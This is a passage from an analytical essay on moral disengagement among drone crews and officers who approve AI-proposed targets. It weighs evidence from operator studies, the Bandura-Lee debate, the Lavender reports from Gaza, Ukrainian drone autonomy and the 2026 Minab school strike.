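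There is little evidence from other countries. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, tested 41 Israeli drone operators, 78 percent of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels used for diagnosis. Low averages don't rule out a few severe cases, however, and a small sample can miss them entirely. If a condition affects 3 percent of operators, a sample of 41 has about a 29 percent chance of including no one who has it.

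*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review from Chinese military hospitals, reports more guilt and shame among operators who carry out strikes than among those who only watch. This would fit the idea that operators feel responsible for their own strikes. But the review bases this claim partly on a study by Nelson and colleagues that did not compare the two roles. It also gives that study's PTSD rate as 8.2 percent instead of 3.26 percent, so its summary needs checking against better studies.

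### Distress and the moment of firing

Guilt about a strike is evidence against complete moral disengagement, because a completely disengaged drone operator would not feel guilty about killing. But the questionnaires in these studies mostly measure other problems, which can arise without such guilt. Someone who changes from day to night shifts every month may sleep badly and quarrel at home because of the schedule, and a crew member may develop PTSD after watching soldiers on their own side die.

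Low distress is also hard to interpret. An operator may feel calm because she checked the target carefully and believes the strike was right, because she has good friends in the squadron, or because she has stopped thinking of the target as a person. Nelson and colleagues mention the theory that remote combat encourages a video-game mentality and so reduces the risk of PTSD. If that theory is correct, low rates of PTSD could be a sign of moral disengagement.

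The timing of an operator's distress also matters. Suppose she thinks only about the missile's angle and the target's speed until she fires. Ten minutes later she watches a family find the body, and she feels terrible for months. Her distress is evidence of a conscience, but it came too late to affect that strike. It might make her more careful next time or lead her to shut out thoughts of the victims more firmly.

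In the US Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, those who were stressed, angry or anxious were more likely to say that they had mistreated non-combatants, so distress does not necessarily make people behave better.

A better test would look at what crews do before they fire, including how long they study a target, what questions they ask, and how often they decline a strike that the rules allow. No public study of drone crews seems to report this information.

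### Bandura and Lee on drone crews

In 2017, in the British magazine *The Psychologist*, Albert Bandura and Peter Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth, disagreed about moral disengagement among drone pilots. Bandura wrote that the pilots switch their moral control off every day for work and on again for family life, and he thought this switching was itself a major source of stress. He also pointed to language that hides killing, such as "touchdowns" and "jackpots" for successful strikes.

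Bandura acknowledged that secrecy left little information about pilots' attitudes, values or inner lives. He relied on published accounts and on the fact that pilots kept carrying out strikes. By his account, killing combatants did not distress them, because they felt morally justified, but close-up video of dead women, children and other civilians haunted them. His theory is that moral disengagement is selective, so evidence that some pilots suffer does not refute it.

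Bandura rejected the Air Force's view that heavy workloads caused the crews' distress, and thought seeing the people they killed was a more likely cause. Chappelle's surveys support the Air Force on general distress, but Bandura could still be right about guilt, which crew members might not think of as "occupational stress" when filling in a form.

Lee observed British Reaper crews for eight months during operations against Islamic State. He watched missile strikes as they happened and interviewed 72 members of the Reaper community. He argued that video draws crews into events emotionally. One pilot described watching a man for weeks, learning when he ate and seeing him play with his children. After the strike, the crew kept the aircraft overhead and watched his wife and children react when people brought them the body.

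British crews worked under a rule of zero civilian casualties, and Lee reported that they regularly refused shots that might kill civilians. Sometimes they then had to watch friendly soldiers remain under fire. Lee thought that crews suffered in these cases because they were morally engaged. He took the emergence of PTSD among drone operators as a further sign of this engagement.

In his response, Bandura accepted that such crews face a dilemma. If they hold fire, they fail soldiers they feel bound to protect, and if they shoot, they may kill civilians. Either choice can cause moral injury. But he maintained that soldiers need to disengage morally from killing to avoid emotional devastation.

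Lee and Bandura also disagreed about a sensor operator who called Islamic State fighters "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because of their atrocities. Lee thought that comparing the strikes with those atrocities could be a legitimate moral judgment. Bandura thought the operator was treating the enemy as less than human. The quotation alone cannot show who was right, because a person can judge that rapists and murderers are legitimate targets and still regard them as human.

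Lee has better evidence than Bandura on whether crews are generally indifferent, because he interviewed them and watched them work, while Bandura had no comparable data. The refused shots are especially useful evidence because the crews could have fired at that moment. But they are limited evidence of conscience, because the rules forbade risking civilians, and a crew that had stopped caring might also have held fire to avoid trouble. Lee does not report in his letter how many shots crews refused, or how often they declined strikes that the rules permitted.

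Interviews have their own selection problem. Serving crew members may want to defend their profession, and those most harmed by the work may have left. Secrecy also limits what crew members can tell a researcher about particular strikes. It can make treatment harder too, so Chappelle and colleagues recommended giving units psychologists with top secret clearances.

### Attitudes to force and to autonomous weapons

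Surveys of the public provide larger samples but are less directly related to the work of operating weapons. Reichert's *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force* reviewed 12 articles containing 15 studies. People who scored higher on moral disengagement were more likely to support military force. One of the studies used a national random sample of Americans and was under way when the attacks of 11 September 2001 occurred. Support for force rose after the attacks, and differences in moral disengagement statistically accounted for the whole rise.

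This does not show that disengagement caused the support. Reichert points out that most of the research used surveys that did not control for other influences. The usual measure, the "Peace Test", asks people whether they agree with using force under 15 conditions, so it partly measures the support for force that it is supposed to explain. The research also does not show how people behave when operating a weapon.

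Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed two samples about autonomous weapons. The first was 239 staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 military and 90 civilian, and the second was 294 civilians recruited online. Each participant read about a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul in Iraq. The drone destroys a car carrying four suspected attackers and also kills five children playing near the road.

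Some participants read that a person operated the drone, and others that it was autonomous. A third version added that the autonomous drone weighed the pros and cons before attacking. Participants then rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

The defence staff gave the human-operated drone an average of 36 for respecting human dignity, compared with 28 and 24 for the two autonomous versions. They also trusted it more and worried about it less. The online participants also worried more about the autonomous drones, but their ratings for trust and dignity differed little between the drones. These results suggest that defence staff share campaigners' concern about dignity, since they judged the same deaths differently depending on who or what controlled the drone.

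Defence staff blamed the human-operated drone slightly more (23, compared with 15 and 18 for the autonomous ones), while the online participants blamed the autonomous drones much more (about 50, compared with 29). Participants rated the statement "The drone is to blame for the action", which does not mention the operator or the commander, so someone who held the operator fully responsible could have given the drone a score of zero. The answers therefore do not show whether automation makes soldiers feel less responsible.

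*Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (Verdiesen, 2020), a thesis based partly on the same Dutch survey, found that the defence staff attributed more thought, free will and goal-setting to an autonomous weapon than to the human-operated drone. Verdiesen had expected military personnel to regard the autonomous weapon as a tool without a mind. The finding could matter for displacement of responsibility, because it is easier to blame something that seems to make choices.

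The Dutch sample was not representative. About 40 military personnel received the survey and passed it on to others. The plain autonomous version also had 32 more usable responses than the human-operated one. Verdiesen suggests that some people who expected a survey on autonomous weapons may have dropped out when they read about an ordinary drone, which would make the groups less comparable.

How far people say they trust a system in a questionnaire can also differ from how far they trust it when using it. An officer who tells a researcher that he distrusts AI might still approve its targets when he is tired and has two hundred to review, so a good survey would ask about trust and then test the same people in a simulator. More recent evidence about use comes from Kahn and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which West Point cadets rarely adopted the AI's wrong answers when they could check for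 themselves.

### A platoon leader's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos draws on his experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

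Ramos defends human judgment with a case in which it failed. He accepts that AI might have helped there by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He objects to letting them make the final decision in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He thinks understanding such a scene requires a grasp of intent and context that a machine will not gain from more data.

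His story supports part of this argument by showing how an experienced leader can be misled when several sources agree, a problem that software could share. If three sources are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases. But if a common cause, such as an early report that everyone believes, misleads all three in 5 percent of cases, they will be wrong together at least 50 times as often. Software or a person combining the sources would need to detect that dependence.

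Ramos's account also shows that approving an attack does not have to make someone feel less responsible for it. He did not fire the shots but approved an attack that other people proposed, much as a weapon supervisor does, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. But he knew the people who fired and the people they hit, and he was on the same mountain. One officer's recollection after 17 years cannot show how common his reaction is, or whether he would have felt the same about strangers selected by software.

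### From flying one drone to supervising many

Drone crews are the best-studied people who kill from a distance, but they still steer the aircraft, follow the target, and fire and guide the missile by hand, which is work that autonomous weapons would take over. Their experience, like the laboratory experiments in which people operated a machine remotely, is therefore better evidence about the effects of distance than about the effects of automation.

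A supervisor could have far less time for each target than a Reaper crew does. A crew that watches one man for eight hours a day over two weeks sees 112 hours of his life before the strike. A supervisor who has to approve or reject 200 targets in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each. If crews become morally engaged by watching people for so long, as Lee's interviews suggest, the supervisor may never have enough time to become engaged in the same way.

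That would probably reduce distress as well, since the supervisor would see fewer deaths in detail. A military that judged the new job by its PTSD rate might then conclude it was an improvement. But supervisors might instead suffer more, because they would answer for many strikes they had little time to check. Results from drone crews cannot show which effect is larger.

Armed forces could study how supervising several drones affects crews' sense of responsibility by comparing them with crews who control one drone on similar missions. Researchers would need to ask about responsibility and guilt for particular strikes, soon afterwards and again years later, and measure general distress. They would also need records of the strikes that each person questioned or refused. Most of those records would be classified, so researchers would need clearances. Crew members would need assurance that they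 could not be grounded for answering honestly.

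## What reports from recent wars show

Some armies already ask people to approve many targets that software proposes, with far less time for each than a drone crew has. Reports from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran describe this work, but their sources differ in knowledge and motives. Officials speak on the record and usually defend their institution. Anonymous witnesses may know more, but readers cannot check who they are. Manufacturers have products to sell, and outside analysts often rely only on published information. The best source would be a named officer describing their own decisions, but the main reports on targeting in these wars include almost no such accounts.

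### Lavender

The best-known account from Gaza is *'Lavender'* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run together. The article relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets.

They said that a program called Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns from data on known members, such as their patterns of communication, and finds other people who resemble them. Four of the officers said that it had marked about 37,000 people. Lavender is a decision-support system rather than a weapon, because it does not fire anything.

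Before the war, an officer who wanted to target someone at home had to cross-check evidence of the person's rank and find out where he lived. The officers said this changed about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists of junior militants without examining the evidence behind each name. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He said he had "zero added value as a human". A separate check of expected harm to civilians followed.

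In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the military may attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of each target's military value and the likely harm to civilians. UPI (2024) reports that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also publicly defended the use of Lavender.

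The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture an Israeli commander gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. In footage that +972 obtained, "Col. Yoav", who led a data science centre in military intelligence, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He also said people make the decisions. The army had used this system in 2021, so the lecture supports the officers' account of what such software does, but not their account of how they checked its output in the later war.

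The IDF's denial and the officers' testimony about checking can both be true, because the IDF statement mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal analysis comparing the two accounts, adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

The officers' motives for talking also matter. According to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, the reporter Yuval Abraham has two kinds of source. Some believe they took part in crimes and want Israelis to know, while others see nothing wrong with what they did. One of the officers in the Lavender report defended accepting the system's errors. People with opposite views describe the same practice, which makes the account more credible, but six officers cannot show how typical a 20-second check was. Israeli military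 censors also review reporting on the army, so the published account may lack details that would strengthen or weaken it.

Outside analysts have added a little. Human Rights Watch (2024) drew partly on data the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, and criticised the military's digital tools for relying on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, infers that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but concedes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

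### What a person can check in 20 seconds

In 20 seconds, an officer can read about 80 words at a normal speed, or play a recording, hear a man's voice and press a key. The officers said that people in Gaza often changed phones or passed them to relatives, but 20 seconds is too short to find out whether a phone still belongs to the person on file. If a militant gives his phone to his brother, the voice check will not detect the change, because the brother's voice is also male.

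Suppose that Lavender marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are errors, of whom 20 are women. The voice check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 errors among 980 targets, or 8.2 percent. It cannot catch any of the 80 men, however carefully the officer listens. (The report does not make clear whether the army measured its 10 percent error rate before or after this check.)

The 10 percent error rate is uncertain too, since a sample of 300 people, for example, would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 14 percent. Lowering the score threshold matters more than this sampling error. B. said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it didn't have enough targets. If the top 20,000 names contained 10 percent errors and the next 17,000 contained 30 percent, the whole list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19 percent. A sample drawn before the army lowered the threshold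 would not show this increase. B. gave 37,000 as the peak number of potential targets, not the number of strikes.

If the testimony is accurate, the short check looks like a policy rather than a result of his workload. One of the officers said as much, explaining that you don't want to invest manpower and time in a junior militant. Checking fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes 17 minutes. Even the complete list would have been manageable, because ten minutes on each of 37,000 names comes to about 6,200 hours, or 12 days of work for 50 analysts on ten-hour shifts. Ten minutes would let an officer read some of the evidence, though it may not be enough to establish who somebody is.

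### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, the pressure to make drones more autonomous comes largely from jamming. A pilot often loses the radio link close to the target, where jamming is strongest and a low-flying drone loses line of sight to the pilot's transmitter. Terminal guidance lets the drone continue towards a target the pilot has already selected.

This weakens the pilot's decision more if the link fails farther from the target. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the pilot's choice is still recent when it hits. If the link fails 5 km away, the drone flies on for three minutes, and a lorry at 50 km/h can travel 2.5 km in that time. In both cases the pilot can no longer call off the attack if the crew surrenders or a bus pulls up alongside.

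In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and that each drone could adjust its path after losing its link, identify and prioritise targets with its own computer vision, and detonate on impact. The software may therefore have chosen which aircraft within a group to hit. That would probably still count as semi-autonomous under the US definition, since a particular row of parked bombers is a discrete group and, unlike a formation of tanks, cannot scatter within minutes. Just Security's account was written by an analyst, quotes none of the operators, and does not establish how many drones lost their links or whether the software ever picked an aircraft by itself.

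The Russian V2U may go further. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. This claim calls for some caution because it concerns an enemy's weapon, although Ukraine has better opportunities than most to examine wreckage. A captured drone's computer could show that the drone is able to select targets. It would be much weaker evidence of the crew's orders, because a crew could send the same drone to a vehicle they had chosen or let it search for its own target.

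A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against logistics convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes. A missing data link is compatible with both accounts, since the operator could have selected the target before the link ended.

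| Weapon or operation | Who selected the target | Kind of source | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | Pilot, before the link failed | Analyst | How often the drone switches to the wrong object |
| Operation Spiderweb | Operators chose groups | Analyst | Whether software chose individual aircraft |
| V2U | Software, if the claim is right | Ukrainian officials, about an enemy weapon | Whether Russian crews let it choose |
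| Kargu-2 in Libya | Disputed | UN report, against the maker's claim | Whether it attacked anything that nobody had chosen |

### AI in the Iran war

US officials acknowledge that they used AI to help choose targets in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans gave the approval, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. A Pentagon official said more broadly that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that NDTV carried.

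The main tool was Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, which combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The fullest account of its use is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times republished as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). People involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

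### The school at Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, reported at least 156 deaths, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The witnesses' accounts are strong evidence of what the missiles did, but the witnesses could not know how the target was chosen.

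The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States carried it out, officials told The New York Times (2026). Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data may have been the reason. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a full investigation under a general from outside Central Command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Officials said in the autumn that the investigation's report had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November 72news.ru, a Russian site summarising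 an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the reasons for the strike were still not public.

Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. Some who had worked directly on the inquiry told Bloomberg that several failures had combined. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite pictures showed a separate entrance by 2017 and a football pitch by 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Staff later had little time to finalise targets, and some relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag outdated information. Hegseth had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

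Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This claim deserves caution because Palantir made the software, but it is consistent with the rest of the account, because the site had been mislabeled for years before anyone entered it into Maven.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports a different failure, described by three of CNN's sources. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did issue warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". Expecting Maven to flag stale information suggests automation bias, whereas people who dismiss an alert either trust the machine too little or are in too much of a hurry to heed it. Both accounts could be right if they concern different software or different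 staff, but the two failures call for different remedies.

United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not taken every practicable step to check whether the school was a military target, and they considered this worse than negligence. Their finding concerns the attacker's legal duty to verify targets and does not attribute the strike to AI. The evidence so far suggests that old data caused the error and that several people and systems failed to catch it. Anonymous officials said reliance on AI was one contributing factor, but no official finding has confirmed this.

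### Selected by an operator, in form

The reported strikes in Gaza and Minab did not require autonomous weapons. The Israeli officers described aircraft dropping bombs, many of them unguided, on people an officer had approved as targets. The Tomahawks hit a site that had passed through a review process that traditionally includes analysts, lawyers and commanders. An official could truthfully say that humans selected the targets in both cases.

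That statement can remain true even when the human adds almost nothing. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum for what the operator who selects a target must know or how long they must look, so an army could satisfy it with an operator whose only check is listening for a man's voice.

Involving many people does not solve the problem if they all depend on the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval headquarters will assess the attack on that basis, and a launch crew that receives only coordinates cannot recognise a school. At Minab, the useful information was in a satellite picture and one analyst's separate log.

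A more informative question would be whether the person's check could have stopped an attack on a wrong target. By B.'s account, his check could save a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man. If Just Security is right, the Spiderweb operators could see what they were choosing and pick something else. To stop a mistaken attack, a supervisor needs some evidence beyond the software's conclusion, enough time to use it and permission to reject the target.

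The problem is older than these programs. In Pakistan and Afghanistan, the United States carried out "signature strikes" on groups of men whose behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing who they were. Güneysu argues that this reasoning was already algorithmic, although human operators made the final decision. AI can apply such patterns to a whole population.

### The case for more software

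People also misidentify targets without much help from AI. A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians after such a mistake. Neither the IDF nor +972 gives an error rate for officers who worked through the evidence by hand, so Lavender's 10 percent rate can't be compared with theirs. If the officers' rate was 15 percent, for example, the software improved identification. It could still have led to more wrongful deaths, because the army approved so many more targets.

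B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism like the software more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Ronald Arkin makes a similar argument, that machines without anger might behave better than soldiers.

Software could also have helped at Minab. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to examine. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that should disqualify a target. According to a person familiar with the work, these have caught some anomalies. This account is the most direct evidence that such tools help, but it comes from one anonymous source and does not include how many anomalies were real or how many errors the functions missed.

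Saving time is useful only if commanders use some of it to check targets. Spending ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets against recent satellite pictures would take 167 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 17 analysts. Maven appears to have saved enough work to make that possible. The officials' account suggests that commanders used the speed to prepare a larger attack sooner, and the officers in Gaza likewise described constant pressure for more targets.

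### Why motives and lost skill stay hidden

Wartime reporters can uncover procedures much more easily than they can learn why someone approved a target. Several people can independently describe what a rule allowed or what appeared on a screen, and a leaked document may confirm their accounts.

B. said he kept his checks to 20 seconds because the army did not require more, the system had "proven itself", and superiors shouted for more targets. He also said that the machine "did it coldly" and "that made it easier". The last remark sounds like moral disengagement, but he was explaining himself to a journalist months later and may not have known which reason mattered most at the time. There is also no way to compare him with an officer who did the same job without the software.

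The reports provide even less evidence of deskilling. The change to brief checks in Gaza happened about two weeks into the war, far too soon for experienced officers to have forgotten how to examine evidence. Central Command lost expertise in civilian harm because Hegseth removed nine of the ten people who had it, not because individuals lost a skill they no longer practised.

The Minab report might fill some of the gaps by showing which warnings staff saw and how long they spent reviewing the site. Both the House and Senate defence bills would require its release, at least to Congress. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but people facing possible discipline have good reason to overstate how carefully they checked.
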